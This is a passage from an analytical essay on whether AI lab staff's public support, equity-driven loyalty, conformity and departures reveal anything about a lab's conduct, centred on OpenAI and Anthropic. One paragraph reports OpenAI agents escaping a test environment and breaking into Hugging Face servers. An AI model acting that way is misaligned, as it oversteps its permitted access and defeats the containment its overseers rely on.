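These figures do not prove that stock options kept any employee from reporting misconduct. Call and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence was circumstantial, because they could not observe why employees did or did not report. In a published discussion of the paper, Sloan agreed, found some of the results puzzling and called for more research to rule out other explanations. One possibility is that fast-growing firms with little cash both pay their staff in options and are under more pressure to exaggerate their earnings. Another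 is that the firms without a whistleblower had hidden their misconduct better, so fewer employees knew about it.

The finding also applies better to some kinds of misconduct at an AI lab than to others. Accounting fraud directly keeps the share price up. Hiding a dangerous flaw in a model shortly before a tender offer would do the same, and employees who knew would have a similar reason to keep quiet. Bullying a researcher who raises objections does little for the share price, so colleagues' equity gives them less reason to conceal it.

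### Vesting and the decision to stay

The evidence that equity keeps people in their jobs is stronger. Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep (2018), in *The Option to Quit*, followed staff turnover at many American workplaces after their companies gave ordinary employees large option grants. Such options typically vest in three years, and anyone who leaves earlier forfeits them.

In the three years after a large grant of stock options, annual turnover fell by about 2 percentage points. If a firm normally loses 20% of its staff each year and half of them received options, turnover in that half would have to fall from 20% to 16% to produce this drop. The effect appeared only where the stock market had done well since the grant. This supports the view that the options caused the drop, because unvested options are worth little after prices fall and should no longer keep staff from leaving.

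Most of the effect was temporary. In the fourth year, when the options had probably vested, turnover rose enough to reverse 87% of the earlier reduction. A firm that normally loses 200 of its 1,000 employees a year would lose about 180 in each of the first three years and about 252 in the fourth, for a total of 792 instead of 800. Someone who watched only the first three years might conclude that staff had become more satisfied, when most of the additional employees who stayed were waiting for their options.

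*Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options* (Gong, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) found the same pattern in records of individual employees by comparing quitting rates just before and just after vesting dates. It estimated that the quitting rate among option owners rose by 88% to 239% shortly after vesting, and that the options had delayed departures by three to five months. The effect appeared only among people who left voluntarily, and it was larger when their options were worth more.

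How much an outsider can learn from an employee's decision to stay depends on its timing. Staying through the month before a large vesting date is very weak evidence of loyalty, because almost anyone would wait for the payout. Staying afterward is somewhat stronger evidence, even if the employee doesn't give her reasons, because money is no longer as obvious an explanation.

### The money at stake in 2026

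The sums are now far larger than in 2023. Wilson (2026) reports in *AI liquidity* that by June 2026 OpenAI had completed at least eight share sales in five years, which brought its employees more than $9 billion. 李 reports in *IPO前再套现*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that OpenAI completed another sale in August, worth about $7 billion, at a valuation of $852 billion, roughly ten times that of the Thrive sale. The August sale followed one of $6.6 billion in October 2025, which 李 misdates to 2024.

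Wilson reports that Anthropic held its first buyback later, in May 2025, after investors had valued it at $58 billion, and arranged another sale in early 2026. By June 2026 its valuation had reached $900 billion. Ignoring dilution by new investors, a holding worth $1 million at the $58 billion valuation would have grown to about $15 million.

Anthropic then filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and went public in November at $83 a share. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) puts the value of staff options and restricted stock units (promises of shares once certain conditions are met) at about $232.5 billion at that price. Compton's *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (2026) gives nearly the same total. That is an average of $43.9 million for each of some 5,300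 employees.

That average is higher than what a typical employee holds. Anthropic did not disclose how the awards are distributed, and early staff presumably hold much more than recent hires. The figure also doesn't subtract taxes or the roughly $5.2 billion employees would have to pay to exercise their options.

The stock units that had not yet met their service condition matter most for retention, because their holders had to keep working at Anthropic to receive them. There were about 1.03 billion, worth $85 billion at the offer price, or an average of $16 million per employee. Even if most staff have only a small fraction of that average, many would lose a great deal by leaving now.

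MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that insiders could not yet sell billions of their shares after trading began, and that the price fell from $111.50 at the opening to $88.30 by the end of that week. Someone with 100,000 locked-up shares would have lost $2.3 million on paper in a few days. An employee in that position has a reason to avoid public remarks that might push the price down further.

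In the longer run, though, a listing should loosen the company's hold on its staff. Employees with vested, unlocked shares in a public company can sell them through a broker without being invited to a tender offer. Anthropic's filing sets out dates on which additional restricted shares may become eligible for resale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). After those dates, praise from staff who have sold most of their equity will deserve more weight than their praise does today.

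Palazzolo, in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, raises the possibility of a wave of departures. If one comes, the turnover studies suggest that some of those leaving will have wanted to go for a while or will no longer need a salary. It would be a mistake to read the whole wave as a sudden loss of confidence in Anthropic, or low turnover before the listing as approval.

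OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 but may postpone it until 2027, according to Сарычева in *OpenAI выкупила акции сотрудников на $7 млрд*. Until it lists, its staff have an unusually strong financial reason to stay and to avoid damaging the company's reputation.

### Could equity make staff more vigilant?

Equity might also make loyalty stronger evidence of good conduct. Employees who own part of a lab lose money if misconduct destroys it, so they should want to find problems early and stop them. On this view, a lab whose staff hold a lot of equity has thousands of people with a reason to look for misconduct, and their continued support should reassure outsiders. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out this reasoning for executives, whose long-term wealth depends partly on stopping fraud before it gets out of control.

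Whether equity gives an employee a financial reason to keep quiet about a problem depends largely on how soon she can sell her shares. Suppose she has $2 million of equity and knows of a hidden problem that has a 5% chance each year of making the company worthless. Exposing the problem would remove that risk but immediately cut her equity to $1.6 million. If she can sell next month, she does better by keeping quiet, which leaves her with about $1.99 million on average. If she has to hold the equity for ten years, she does better by speaking up, because the company has only a 60% chance of surviving and keeping quiet leaves her with about $1.2 million on average.

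Tender offers and listings bring the lab's employees closer to the first situation. The same paper cites Rose, Brink and Norman (2018) as finding that unrestricted stock, which the holder is free to sell, reduces whistleblowing. A lab that wanted its employee shareholders to be vigilant would make them hold their shares for many years after vesting, including after they left.

An ordinary employee also has little reason to act like an owner on her own. If her warning saves the company, every shareholder benefits, but only she risks losing her job, so each employee would rather someone else spoke up. *Employee Stock Options* (2025), a literature review, lists this free-rider problem among sceptics' objections to broad option plans. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *On the Use of Option Grants as a Retention Tool* (2020) argues that retention is a more natural reason for granting options than turning staff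 into careful owners, because one ordinary employee's behaviour has a trivial effect on the firm's value.

The limited evidence from other companies does not favour the vigilance theory. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that when ordinary employees received more of their pay in options, their companies did more to make profits look better than they were. The companies did this through business decisions (cutting useful spending to meet a target is a typical example) rather than accounting adjustments. The link was weaker where monitoring was more intense, so outside scrutiny seems to restrain behaviour that employee ownership does not.

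Owning shares also gives staff no financial reason to worry about harm that falls on other people. If a lab's model helps criminals and the lab never pays for the damage, its shares keep their value. A catastrophe large enough to wipe out the shares could harm employees in ways much worse than the financial loss, so owning shares may add little to their reasons for preventing it. Equity is most likely to encourage vigilance about dangers between these extremes, such as a security breach that would drive away the lab's customers.

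An employee who wants to protect the value of her shares will usually prefer to raise a problem inside the company, where it can be fixed without frightening investors. The lab becomes safer if her managers listen, but if they ignore her, she still has a financial reason not to go public.

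## How much does pressure to conform weaken a show of support?

An employee with no equity at stake could still have found it hard to refuse to sign the OpenAI letter. Her colleagues were signing it, executives had signed it, and the ousted CEO whose return it demanded might be running the company again within days. People who can see what others are doing often go along for reasons that have little to do with their own opinions, so the 747 signatures may represent far fewer independent judgements.

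### Hiding a private view

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly stating a view one does not privately hold because of social pressure. In Kuran's account, a person hides her view when she expects other people's reaction to it to hurt her more than the discomfort of misrepresenting herself. Her influence on the outcome hardly matters to this decision, since one voice among hundreds rarely changes the result.

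Each person who pretends makes honesty look riskier to everyone else. Suppose 40 of 100 employees privately support their chief executive and 60 do not, but 30 of the doubters say they support him to avoid trouble. Their colleagues will hear 70 supporters and 30 opponents. Some of the open opponents then start pretending too, which leaves the rest more exposed. Public support can approach 100% in this way while private support stays at 40%.

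### Trusting that others know better

People can also conform without fear. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how sensible people who only want the right answer can end up copying each other. In an informational cascade, a person does best to follow those who went before her, regardless of her own information.

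In their simplest model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person gets a private hint, which is right more often than not, and sees what earlier people chose but not their hints. The first person follows her hint. The second can work out the first person's hint from her choice. If his own hint agrees, he makes the same choice, and if it disagrees, the two hints cancel out and he tosses a coin.

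If the first two people both adopt, the third should adopt too, even if her hint is unfavourable, because their two choices outweigh it. The fourth person knows that the third would have adopted whatever her hint was, so he learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position. Everyone after him also adopts, and their choices add no new information.

In the model, if each person's hint is right 70% of the time, the group ends up in the wrong cascade about 25% of the time. One person relying on her own hint would be wrong 30% of the time, so hundreds of people deciding in sequence are barely more reliable than one. If they pooled their hints, they would almost never be wrong.

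Copying starts even sooner when the best-informed person goes first, because the second person has good reason to ignore his own hint. Bikhchandani and colleagues also cite experiments by Deutsch and Gerard (1955), who found that people rely more on others' information when they are less sure of their own judgement.

Most OpenAI employees were very unsure that weekend, and the early signatories included better-informed executives. Sutskever's name must have been especially persuasive, because he had voted to dismiss Altman and was now demanding his return. An engineer could reasonably have concluded that the case against Altman was weak. Her signature would then be honest, but based on what she took to be Sutskever's judgement rather than an independent one of her own. She might also have misread him, because he could have signed to save the company while still believing Altman had misled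 the board.

The model only partly fits the letter, because it assumes that people see each other's choices but not the reasons for them, whereas OpenAI's staff could talk to each other all weekend. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare their model with a version in which everyone can see all the earlier hints, and in that version a long enough run of contrary hints changes people's choices. Talking would have helped OpenAI's staff in this way only if enough of them knew something about the board's reasons, and very few did.

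Cascades are also fragile, because the whole crowd is following a few early choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a public hint slightly weaker than one person's private information can be enough to make people think for themselves again. Conformity enforced by punishment generally becomes harder to break as more people join. If OpenAI's staff were mainly following colleagues who seemed to know better, a detailed explanation from the board might have stopped the signing even after 500 names. If they were mainly afraid of being left off the list, an explanation would have made less difference. The board never gave one, so this was not tested.

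### Waiting for enough others to join

An employee may also agree with a letter but refuse to be among the first to sign it. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before she will, the point at which she begins to gain more than she loses by joining. He applied the idea to strikes, among other things. Being one of only a few strikers is dangerous, and he expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it. At an AI lab, a famous researcher with offers from three competitors resembles the tenured teacher.

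Granovetter's main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0, who will riot alone, breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody will join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. Newspapers would presumably describe the original crowd as radicals and the new one as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, although the two crowds differ by only one person. Granovetter concludes that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes."

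The same calculation works for any mixture of thresholds. If r(t) is the share of people who have joined by round t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

The process stops when a round brings in nobody new. Granovetter also considers 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation, a measure of how much the thresholds vary, is 12, the formula predicts that only about 4 people will join. If it is 13, almost everyone will. An outsider who saw a crowd of 4 and a crowd of 100 would not guess that they came from groups with nearly the same thresholds.

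Real groups are probably less delicately balanced. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited the model and found that a small amount of randomness in people's behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to such differences, and therefore more predictable. In the riot that stopped at one person, for example, if any of the other 99 people joins on impulse, there are two rioters, which is enough to bring in both people with a threshold of 2, and then everyone else. They also examined how collective action can succeed when the group has only a weak interest in the result. A very high turnout therefore need not mean that people cared much.

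Several people at OpenAI had thresholds close to zero. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned on the Friday, before anyone had organised a letter. If those four had waited to see what others did, far fewer employees might have signed the letter, even with the same opinions.

### How the pressure changed as the list grew

Employees signed the letter by name, and the press reported the running total throughout Monday, so those who had not signed came under increasing pressure to do so.

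Early on, signing was riskier than not signing. The directors still controlled the company, and if they had won, the signatories would have been on record demanding the board's resignation. A person who signed in the first hour or two had more reason to fear the board than Altman, who no longer worked there.

By the evening, refusing to sign had become riskier than signing. When about 500 of the 770 employees had signed, a holdout was one of some 270 people, too many for a returning chief executive to hold a grudge against. At the final count of 747, a holdout was one of only 23, and anyone with the full list and a staff directory could have identified them. So many signatures also made the board much less likely to survive, so it was no longer much of a threat to those who signed.

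The last few hundred signatures are therefore the easiest to explain by preference falsification, but their timing doesn't prove it. A list would grow the same way if everyone agreed with the text and some people slept later on Monday or wanted to read it first.

### Who has described pressure to sign

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman AI, did not sign the letter. He gave his reasons in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which the blogger thezvi summarises in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner agreed that the board should have resigned but objected to details of the letter, particularly that it did not require the new board to be independent. He also said there was pressure to sign.

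His objection is puzzling, because the letter did ask for two new "lead independent directors". He may have wanted the whole board to be independent, or doubted that people suggested by Altman's supporters would be independent. Either way, his objection was fairly narrow. He accepted the staff's main complaint and still withheld his name, which suggests that some people with similar reservations did sign.

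Aschenbrenner also said that before OpenAI fired him in 2024, the company questioned him about his team's loyalty and what he had done during the board crisis. OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was a leak, and The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* relays a report by The Information that he and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, were fired for allegedly sharing confidential information. Aschenbrenner replied that he had removed anything confidential from the document in question. He has a grievance, but thezvi noted that more than a week after the interview, OpenAI had not denied his account.

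thezvi goes too far in concluding from this and similar cases that, if holdouts suffered for refusing, many employees probably signed to protect themselves and the claim of "95% approval" is meaningless. Nobody who signed in November 2023 could have known how OpenAI would treat Aschenbrenner months later, so his treatment can't have influenced them. Their decisions depended on what they expected at the time, and his remark about pressure is better evidence of that than his dismissal. It is still one person's remark, and it doesn't show whether the pressure came from managers, from friends or from the general mood.

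### How many independent opinions the list contains

Statisticians have a simple way to estimate how much information a group loses when its members influence each other. Let n be the number of people and r the correlation between any two people's decisions, once the lab's actual conduct has been taken into account. A correlation of 0 means that knowing one person's decision says nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that everyone always decides alike. The number of independent judgements that would be equally informative is

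n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The formula comes from how errors cancel out. When people judge independently, some are too generous and others too harsh, so the average of a large group is very accurate. But if they all rely on the same memo or follow the same leader, they make the same mistake, which stays in the average however many people take part.

| Assumed correlation | Independent judgements equivalent to 747 signatures |
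|---|---|
| 0 | 747 |
| 0.01 | 88 |
| 0.05 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 |

With a correlation of 0.1, the whole list carries about as much information as ten independent judgements. The 0.1 is an assumption, since nobody has measured the correlation among OpenAI's staff. A correlation of roughly that size would result if each employee had a one-in-three chance of simply doing what the company's leaders did and otherwise decided alone, so the assumption isn't extreme.

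At that correlation, extra signatures soon add little. The first 100 are equivalent to about nine independent judgements, and the other 647 add less than one more. The total can never exceed ten, however many people sign.

Whether employees decided independently greatly affects what an outsider should believe. In the earlier invented example, 95% of staff would sign at a well-run lab and 90% at a badly run one. If all 770 employees had decided independently, 747 signatures and 23 refusals would make it practically certain that the lab was well run. Ten independent signatures would raise an outsider's confidence that it was well run to only about 63%.

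### The case that the staff meant it

Near-unanimity may also be sincere. The board dismissed a popular chief executive at the height of the company's success and would not explain why. Almost any staff might be furious about that, and 97% of them could agree without anyone pressuring them, just as 97% of a town might oppose closing its only hospital.

The arithmetic supports this somewhat. If 90% of OpenAI's employees sincerely agreed with the letter, seven in ten of the others would have had to give in to pressure for the total to reach 97%, which is easy to believe when signing takes a minute. If only half of the staff had agreed, 94% of the others would have had to give in. Pressure that strong is possible, but it would probably have left more evidence than there is. Aschenbrenner's position also fits the view that most signers were sincere, because even he thought the board should go.

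The more plausible explanation is therefore that most employees agreed, with pressure accounting for some of the last signatures. But even sincere signatures weren't independent, because nearly everyone at OpenAI was relying on the same announcement, the same memo and the same few executives. If those executives were wrong about what had happened, hundreds of employees were wrong too.

This matters more for judging whether Altman had been candid with the directors than for judging how the board handled the dismissal, which employees experienced for themselves. On the question of his candour, even ten judgements may be too high an estimate.

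### The dismissals of autumn 2026

Pressure can also stop people from criticising a lab, and outsiders may then mistake their silence for support. This problem was particularly clear when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026.

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. The company let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records. METR is a non-profit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

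The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety team members (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). A week later, the three published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at the company. They wrote that the way OpenAI had handled and discussed their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak" and afraid to work as they had before. They said that staff had previously been able to raise safety concerns, disagree openly and draw on outside experts.

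The three give different accounts of what they were told:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him in a meeting, with nothing in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni said that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied having shared any.
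- Wang said that the reason was her access to an executive's email. OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

Korbak and Balesni also denied being the source of an article in The Information about an OpenAI technique that could make models harder to monitor. They said they had followed the company's norms at the time, when OpenAI was still working out its rules for the investigation.

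OpenAI rejected their interpretation. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that an unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns", and strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter.

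Outsiders cannot settle this dispute from what the two sides have published. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details, which it may have had good reasons to withhold, such as protecting its secrets or avoiding a lawsuit. The researchers would naturally prefer people to think that they lost their jobs for caring about safety.

The two accounts overlap a little. OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling of information "went beyond" the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was part of the complaint. That fits Korbak's version, but it also fits OpenAI's, because an employee can support outside scrutiny and still break the rules about what to share.

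### What silence means when people are afraid

The dismissals could frighten other employees even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Most of the staff presumably know only that three colleagues who worked on safety, two of them closely with outsiders, lost their jobs abruptly. Employees who don't know which rule those colleagues broke can't tell which of their own conversations would break it, and the easiest way to be safe is to have fewer conversations. Wang warned those who remained that "you could be next, without being told why". Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI could do that without discussing anyone's case, and doing so would remove some of the fear.

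The evidence that staff were afraid is limited. It comes from three people who had left the company and were in a bitter dispute with it, though they were probably still in touch with former colleagues. Current employees are best placed to confirm the claim, but if it is true, they are also the least likely to do so publicly.

There is better evidence that people could speak fairly freely before the dismissals. In July 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. Two years earlier, Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, had argued that staff at the leading labs had always been free to discuss their worries about the dangers in public, often with their leaders' support, as long as they didn't reveal confidential information. thezvi, who quotes Achiam, doubted that confidentiality was the only limit. All four current OpenAI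 employees who signed the *Right to Warn* letter in June 2024 did so anonymously, although hundreds of their colleagues had openly signed the letter supporting Altman seven months earlier.

An example with invented numbers shows how fear affects what an outsider can infer from employees' silence. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an employee will speak out publicly within a year at a lab with a serious hidden safety problem, and a 5% chance that someone will raise a false alarm at a lab without one. An outsider who starts out 50% confident that the lab has no such problem should be about 58% confident after a year of silence.

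Now suppose that fear makes employees at both labs five times less likely to speak, so the chances fall to 6% and 1%. A year of silence then raises the outsider's confidence only to about 51%. A public warning still lowers it to about 14%, as it would without the fear. A warning may even deserve more weight when people are afraid, since an employee who expects to lose her job over it will probably want to be surer of her facts.

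Fear can also silence many more people than it frightens. In Granovetter's crowd of 100, everyone joins because one person is willing to act alone. If that person stays at home, nobody joins, although the other 99 are as willing as before. Similarly, many of a lab's employees might be willing to criticise it once a few others had, but outsiders would hear nothing from any of them if the few who might have gone first decided it was too dangerous.

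## How do earlier departures change what the remaining staff say?

Employees who have resigned won't appear in any later staff letter or survey, while those who keep quiet out of fear still work at the lab and may speak up later. If critics are more likely than their colleagues to leave, the remaining staff will sound more and more satisfied even if the lab's conduct never improves. This distortion is usually called survivorship bias.

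### Why staff grow more alike

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed the attraction-selection-attrition model of how an organisation's staff become more alike. People apply to places that appeal to them (attraction), employers hire applicants who seem to fit (selection), and employees who turn out not to fit leave (attrition). Schneider called people's attributes "the fundamental determinants of organizational behavior", in a line quoted by Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*. For example, Schneider (2020), in *People Management in Work Organizations*, writes that accounting firms differ from advertising agencies because different kinds of people go into the two occupations. He also warned that an organisation whose staff are too similar becomes worse at responding to threats, according to Bretz, Ash and Dreher (1988), in *Do People Make the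 Place?*

A researcher who thinks racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) is reckless may never apply to an AI lab. Interviewers may prefer candidates who believe in the company's mission, and an employee who loses faith in the leadership can move to a competitor.

Tests of the model have had mixed results, partly because most of them measured personality. In *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis*, Bretz and Dreher (1990) followed 529 managers, professionals and technical staff whom an oil company had hired between 1964 and 1966. All took a personality test within two years of arriving. The 174 who stayed for the full fifteen years did not differ noticeably in personality from the whole group, and their personalities were no more uniform. The sample was large enough to detect even a very small effect.

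We can learn little about loyalty from that result, because a shy person and an outgoing one can both decide that their employer is dishonest. Bretz and Dreher suggested studying attitudes, values and interests instead, and the evidence on those supports Schneider more. In 1991 O'Reilly and colleagues measured how well people's preferred workplace culture matched their organisation's. The match predicted how satisfied and committed they were a year later, and who had left after two years.

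Hiring may do more than departures to make staff alike. In-Sue Oh and colleagues tracked employees' personalities at three South Korean companies in manufacturing, banking and pharmaceuticals, according to Fox School of Business' *Do Birds of a Feather Fly to Work Together?* Their paper, *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?*, found that selection contributed most to the growing similarity within each company. If the same is true of opinions, a lab could lose very few people and still have a one-sided staff, because it hired people with similar views. Rossetti (2025), in *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations*, points out that workplaces also change people after they arrive. Growing agreement among staff therefore does not prove that dissenters have left.

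### How departures raise satisfaction

Suppose a lab has 100 employees, of whom 70 are content with its conduct and 30 are troubled by it. Over a year, 3 of the content employees and 15 of the troubled ones leave. The lab now has 67 content employees out of 82, so the share who are content has risen from 70% to 82%, even though nobody has changed their mind and the lab has not improved.

The rise comes entirely from the difference in leaving rates. Let p be the share of staff who were content at the start, a the share of content employees who leave, and b the share of troubled employees who leave. The share of the remaining staff who are content is then

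p(1 − a) / (p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)).

In the example, p is 0.7, a is 3/70 and b is 15/30. If a and b are equal, the formula gives p again, so departures cause no distortion, however many people leave.

Departures can also hide a real decline. Suppose the lab's conduct got worse during the year and 9 of the 67 content employees who remained became troubled. A survey would then show that 58 of the 82 employees, or 71%, were content, and managers could truthfully report that satisfaction had not fallen.

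Departures sometimes lower the share of employees who are content instead of raising it. If 15 content employees sold their equity and retired, while all but 3 of the troubled ones stayed to argue for change, that share would fall from 70% to 67%. An outsider therefore needs some evidence about who left before deciding whether to adjust the figure up or down.

When critics leave faster, a badly run lab can look like a well-run one. If 85 of 100 employees are content at a well-run lab and 50 of 100 at a badly run one, praise from a randomly chosen employee has a likelihood ratio of 1.7 in favor of the lab being well run. If 40 troubled employees and 2 content ones then leave the badly run lab, 48 of the remaining 58 are content, or 83%. The ratio falls to about 1.03, so the praise provides almost no evidence. An outsider would learn far more from the 42 departures.

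### Staff who joined after the criticism

Fast hiring can raise the share of content employees further. If the lab with 82 employees hires 100 more, and 90 of the new hires are content, then 157 of its 182 employees are content, or 86%. The 15 troubled employees who remain from the original staff are now 8% of the company.

Newcomers are likely to be content because they took the job after the lab's critics had spoken publicly. Most people who found the criticism convincing would have gone elsewhere. Newcomers also did not see how the lab behaved before they joined, so they may not notice if it has dropped a good practice.

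New employees' decision to join is some evidence in the lab's favor, especially if they had read the criticism and had other offers. But they decided with an outsider's knowledge, so other outsiders can learn little from their choice that they could not have worked out themselves. Some safety researchers also join a lab because it worries them and they hope to make it safer.

OpenAI had about 770 employees at the time of the staff letter and about 1,700 in September 2024, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low*. Even if nobody had left in between, 55% of the staff would have been new. Few salespeople see how a lab tests its models, and Fortune (2024) reported that the hundreds who joined after ChatGPT launched in late 2022 often came from product, sales and marketing, while earlier employees came from AI research or safety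 communities.

### The critics who left OpenAI

OpenAI lost one group of likely critics about three years before the letter. Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, left at the end of 2020, and he and his sister Daniela started Anthropic in 2021 with nine other former OpenAI employees. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Staffers Responsible for Safety Are Jumping Ship* attributes the split to disagreements over safety.

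Counting the eleven people who had left would hardly change the share of employees who signed. If all eleven had stayed and refused, 747 of 781 employees would have signed, or 96% instead of 97%. Their absence may have mattered more for its effect on colleagues, who could have found it easier to refuse if a few senior people had done so openly.

Safety researchers left in larger numbers in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI and resigned that April, estimated in August that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety remained. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reports the estimate and names ten people who had left, including Sutskever and Leike, who had led Aschenbrenner's old team, "superalignment".

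Kokotajlo was a critic of the company, but other reporting supports his figure. At least seven safety employees left between the previous November and May, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*. Together, the two articles name 15 different people, close to the 14 departures his estimate implies.

The reasons for these departures are less certain. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he could not speak for everyone, but he thought people were "sort of individually giving up". OpenAI had dismissed at least two of the 15, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov. Some of the researchers who remained had moved to other teams where they could do similar work, and other OpenAI staff worked on the safety of its current models, so Kokotajlo's estimate doesn't show that OpenAI's safety work as a whole had halved.

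A staff survey that autumn could have been misleading because it would have missed nearly half of the people best placed to judge how OpenAI was preparing for AGI. Until May 2024, exit agreements had also discouraged people who left from speaking publicly.

Kokotajlo was also worried about groupthink among those who stayed. He said that what counts as a reasonable view at a company depends on what most people there think and on their incentives. If so, each sceptic who leaves makes it a little harder for the remaining sceptics to trust their own judgement.

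### What happened to the people who did not sign

In June 2024 thezvi suggested that "a huge portion" of the employees who had not signed the letter for Altman were gone six months later. The claim is hard to check because the most complete public copy of the letter names only 702 of the 770 employees. Gizmodo reported that at least six of the other 68 had left by May 2024: Leike, Aschenbrenner, Saunders, Kokotajlo, the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe and OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy.

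However, most of the 68 eventually signed. If the final count of 747 is right, 45 of them signed after that copy was made and only 23 never did. Aschenbrenner has said he refused, but the copy does not show whether the other five refused or signed late.

The fullest count comes from *How many OpenAI employees who were not among the first 505*, a question on a prediction market, where people bet on future events. Its creator, PatrickLV, compared known departures with successive leaked copies of the letter. The figures below date from shortly after Murati resigned in September 2024, and they are minimums because PatrickLV probably missed some departures.

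| Group | Employees | Known departures | Share who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the first 505 signatures | 505 | 24 | 4.8% |
| Signed later, but in the 702-name copy | 197 | 13 | 6.6% |
| Not in the 702-name copy | 68 | 19 | 27.9% |

The first two rows look about right. Sherwood News had a data company check the same 702 names against LinkedIn and other public employment records, and it found 41 departures, compared with 37 here.

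The last row is less certain, because PatrickLV had no list of the 68 and got that number by subtracting 702 from the reported headcount. If OpenAI had 800 employees, 98 were missing from the copy and 19% of them left. That would still be more than three times the rate among people in the copy, so the pattern is probably real.

thezvi's wording was too strong for the evidence available in June, though. An earlier count by PatrickLV, made before another co-founder, John Schulman, left in August, had confirmed only 7 departures among the 68, or 10%. If all 7 were among the 23 who never signed, 30% of that group had left. If Aschenbrenner was the only one, it was 4%.

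There are several innocent explanations for the pattern. One commenter on PatrickLV's page suggested that some people did not sign at first because it was late at night, and others may have been on leave. Karpathy denied that he had left because of "any particular event, issue or drama". Kokotajlo told Goldman that he had started thinking about leaving before the crisis. That can explain a missing signature, because someone already thinking about leaving has less reason to sign a letter meant to save the company.

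The late hour cannot explain every missing signature. Most of the company was among the first 505 names, but PatrickLV pointed out that the superalignment team, apart from Sutskever, was largely absent. Its members had other reasons to leave, though, since OpenAI dissolved the team after Leike resigned. Three other safety researchers, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Steven Bills and Todor Markov, signed and left anyway. Senior signatories also left, including Murati, Sutskever and Schulman. By late September, only three of OpenAI's 11 founders remained, according to Fortune (2024).

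The most likely explanation is that many of these people had doubts about OpenAI's direction, which made them both less willing to sign and more likely to leave. This is attrition as Schneider described it, and it can happen without the company punishing anyone.

Survivorship had little effect on the overall picture of opinion at OpenAI, but it distorts the picture of its safety staff's views much more. People named in the 702-name copy made up 91% of the 770 employees in November 2023 and, by PatrickLV's count, 93% of those who remained in late September 2024.

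### How to correct for the missing critics

The most direct correction is to list everyone the lab employed on a chosen date and follow all of them, including those who leave. Surveys of current staff leave out people who have already left. Denton (1999), in *The Attraction-Selection-Attrition Model of Organizational Behavior and the Homogeneity of Managerial Personality*, compared 87 managers at a book retailer by length of service and found only partial support for Schneider, but acknowledged that a sample of current employees mixes the effects of attraction, selection and attrition. Bretz and Dreher could isolate attrition because they had test results for people who later left.

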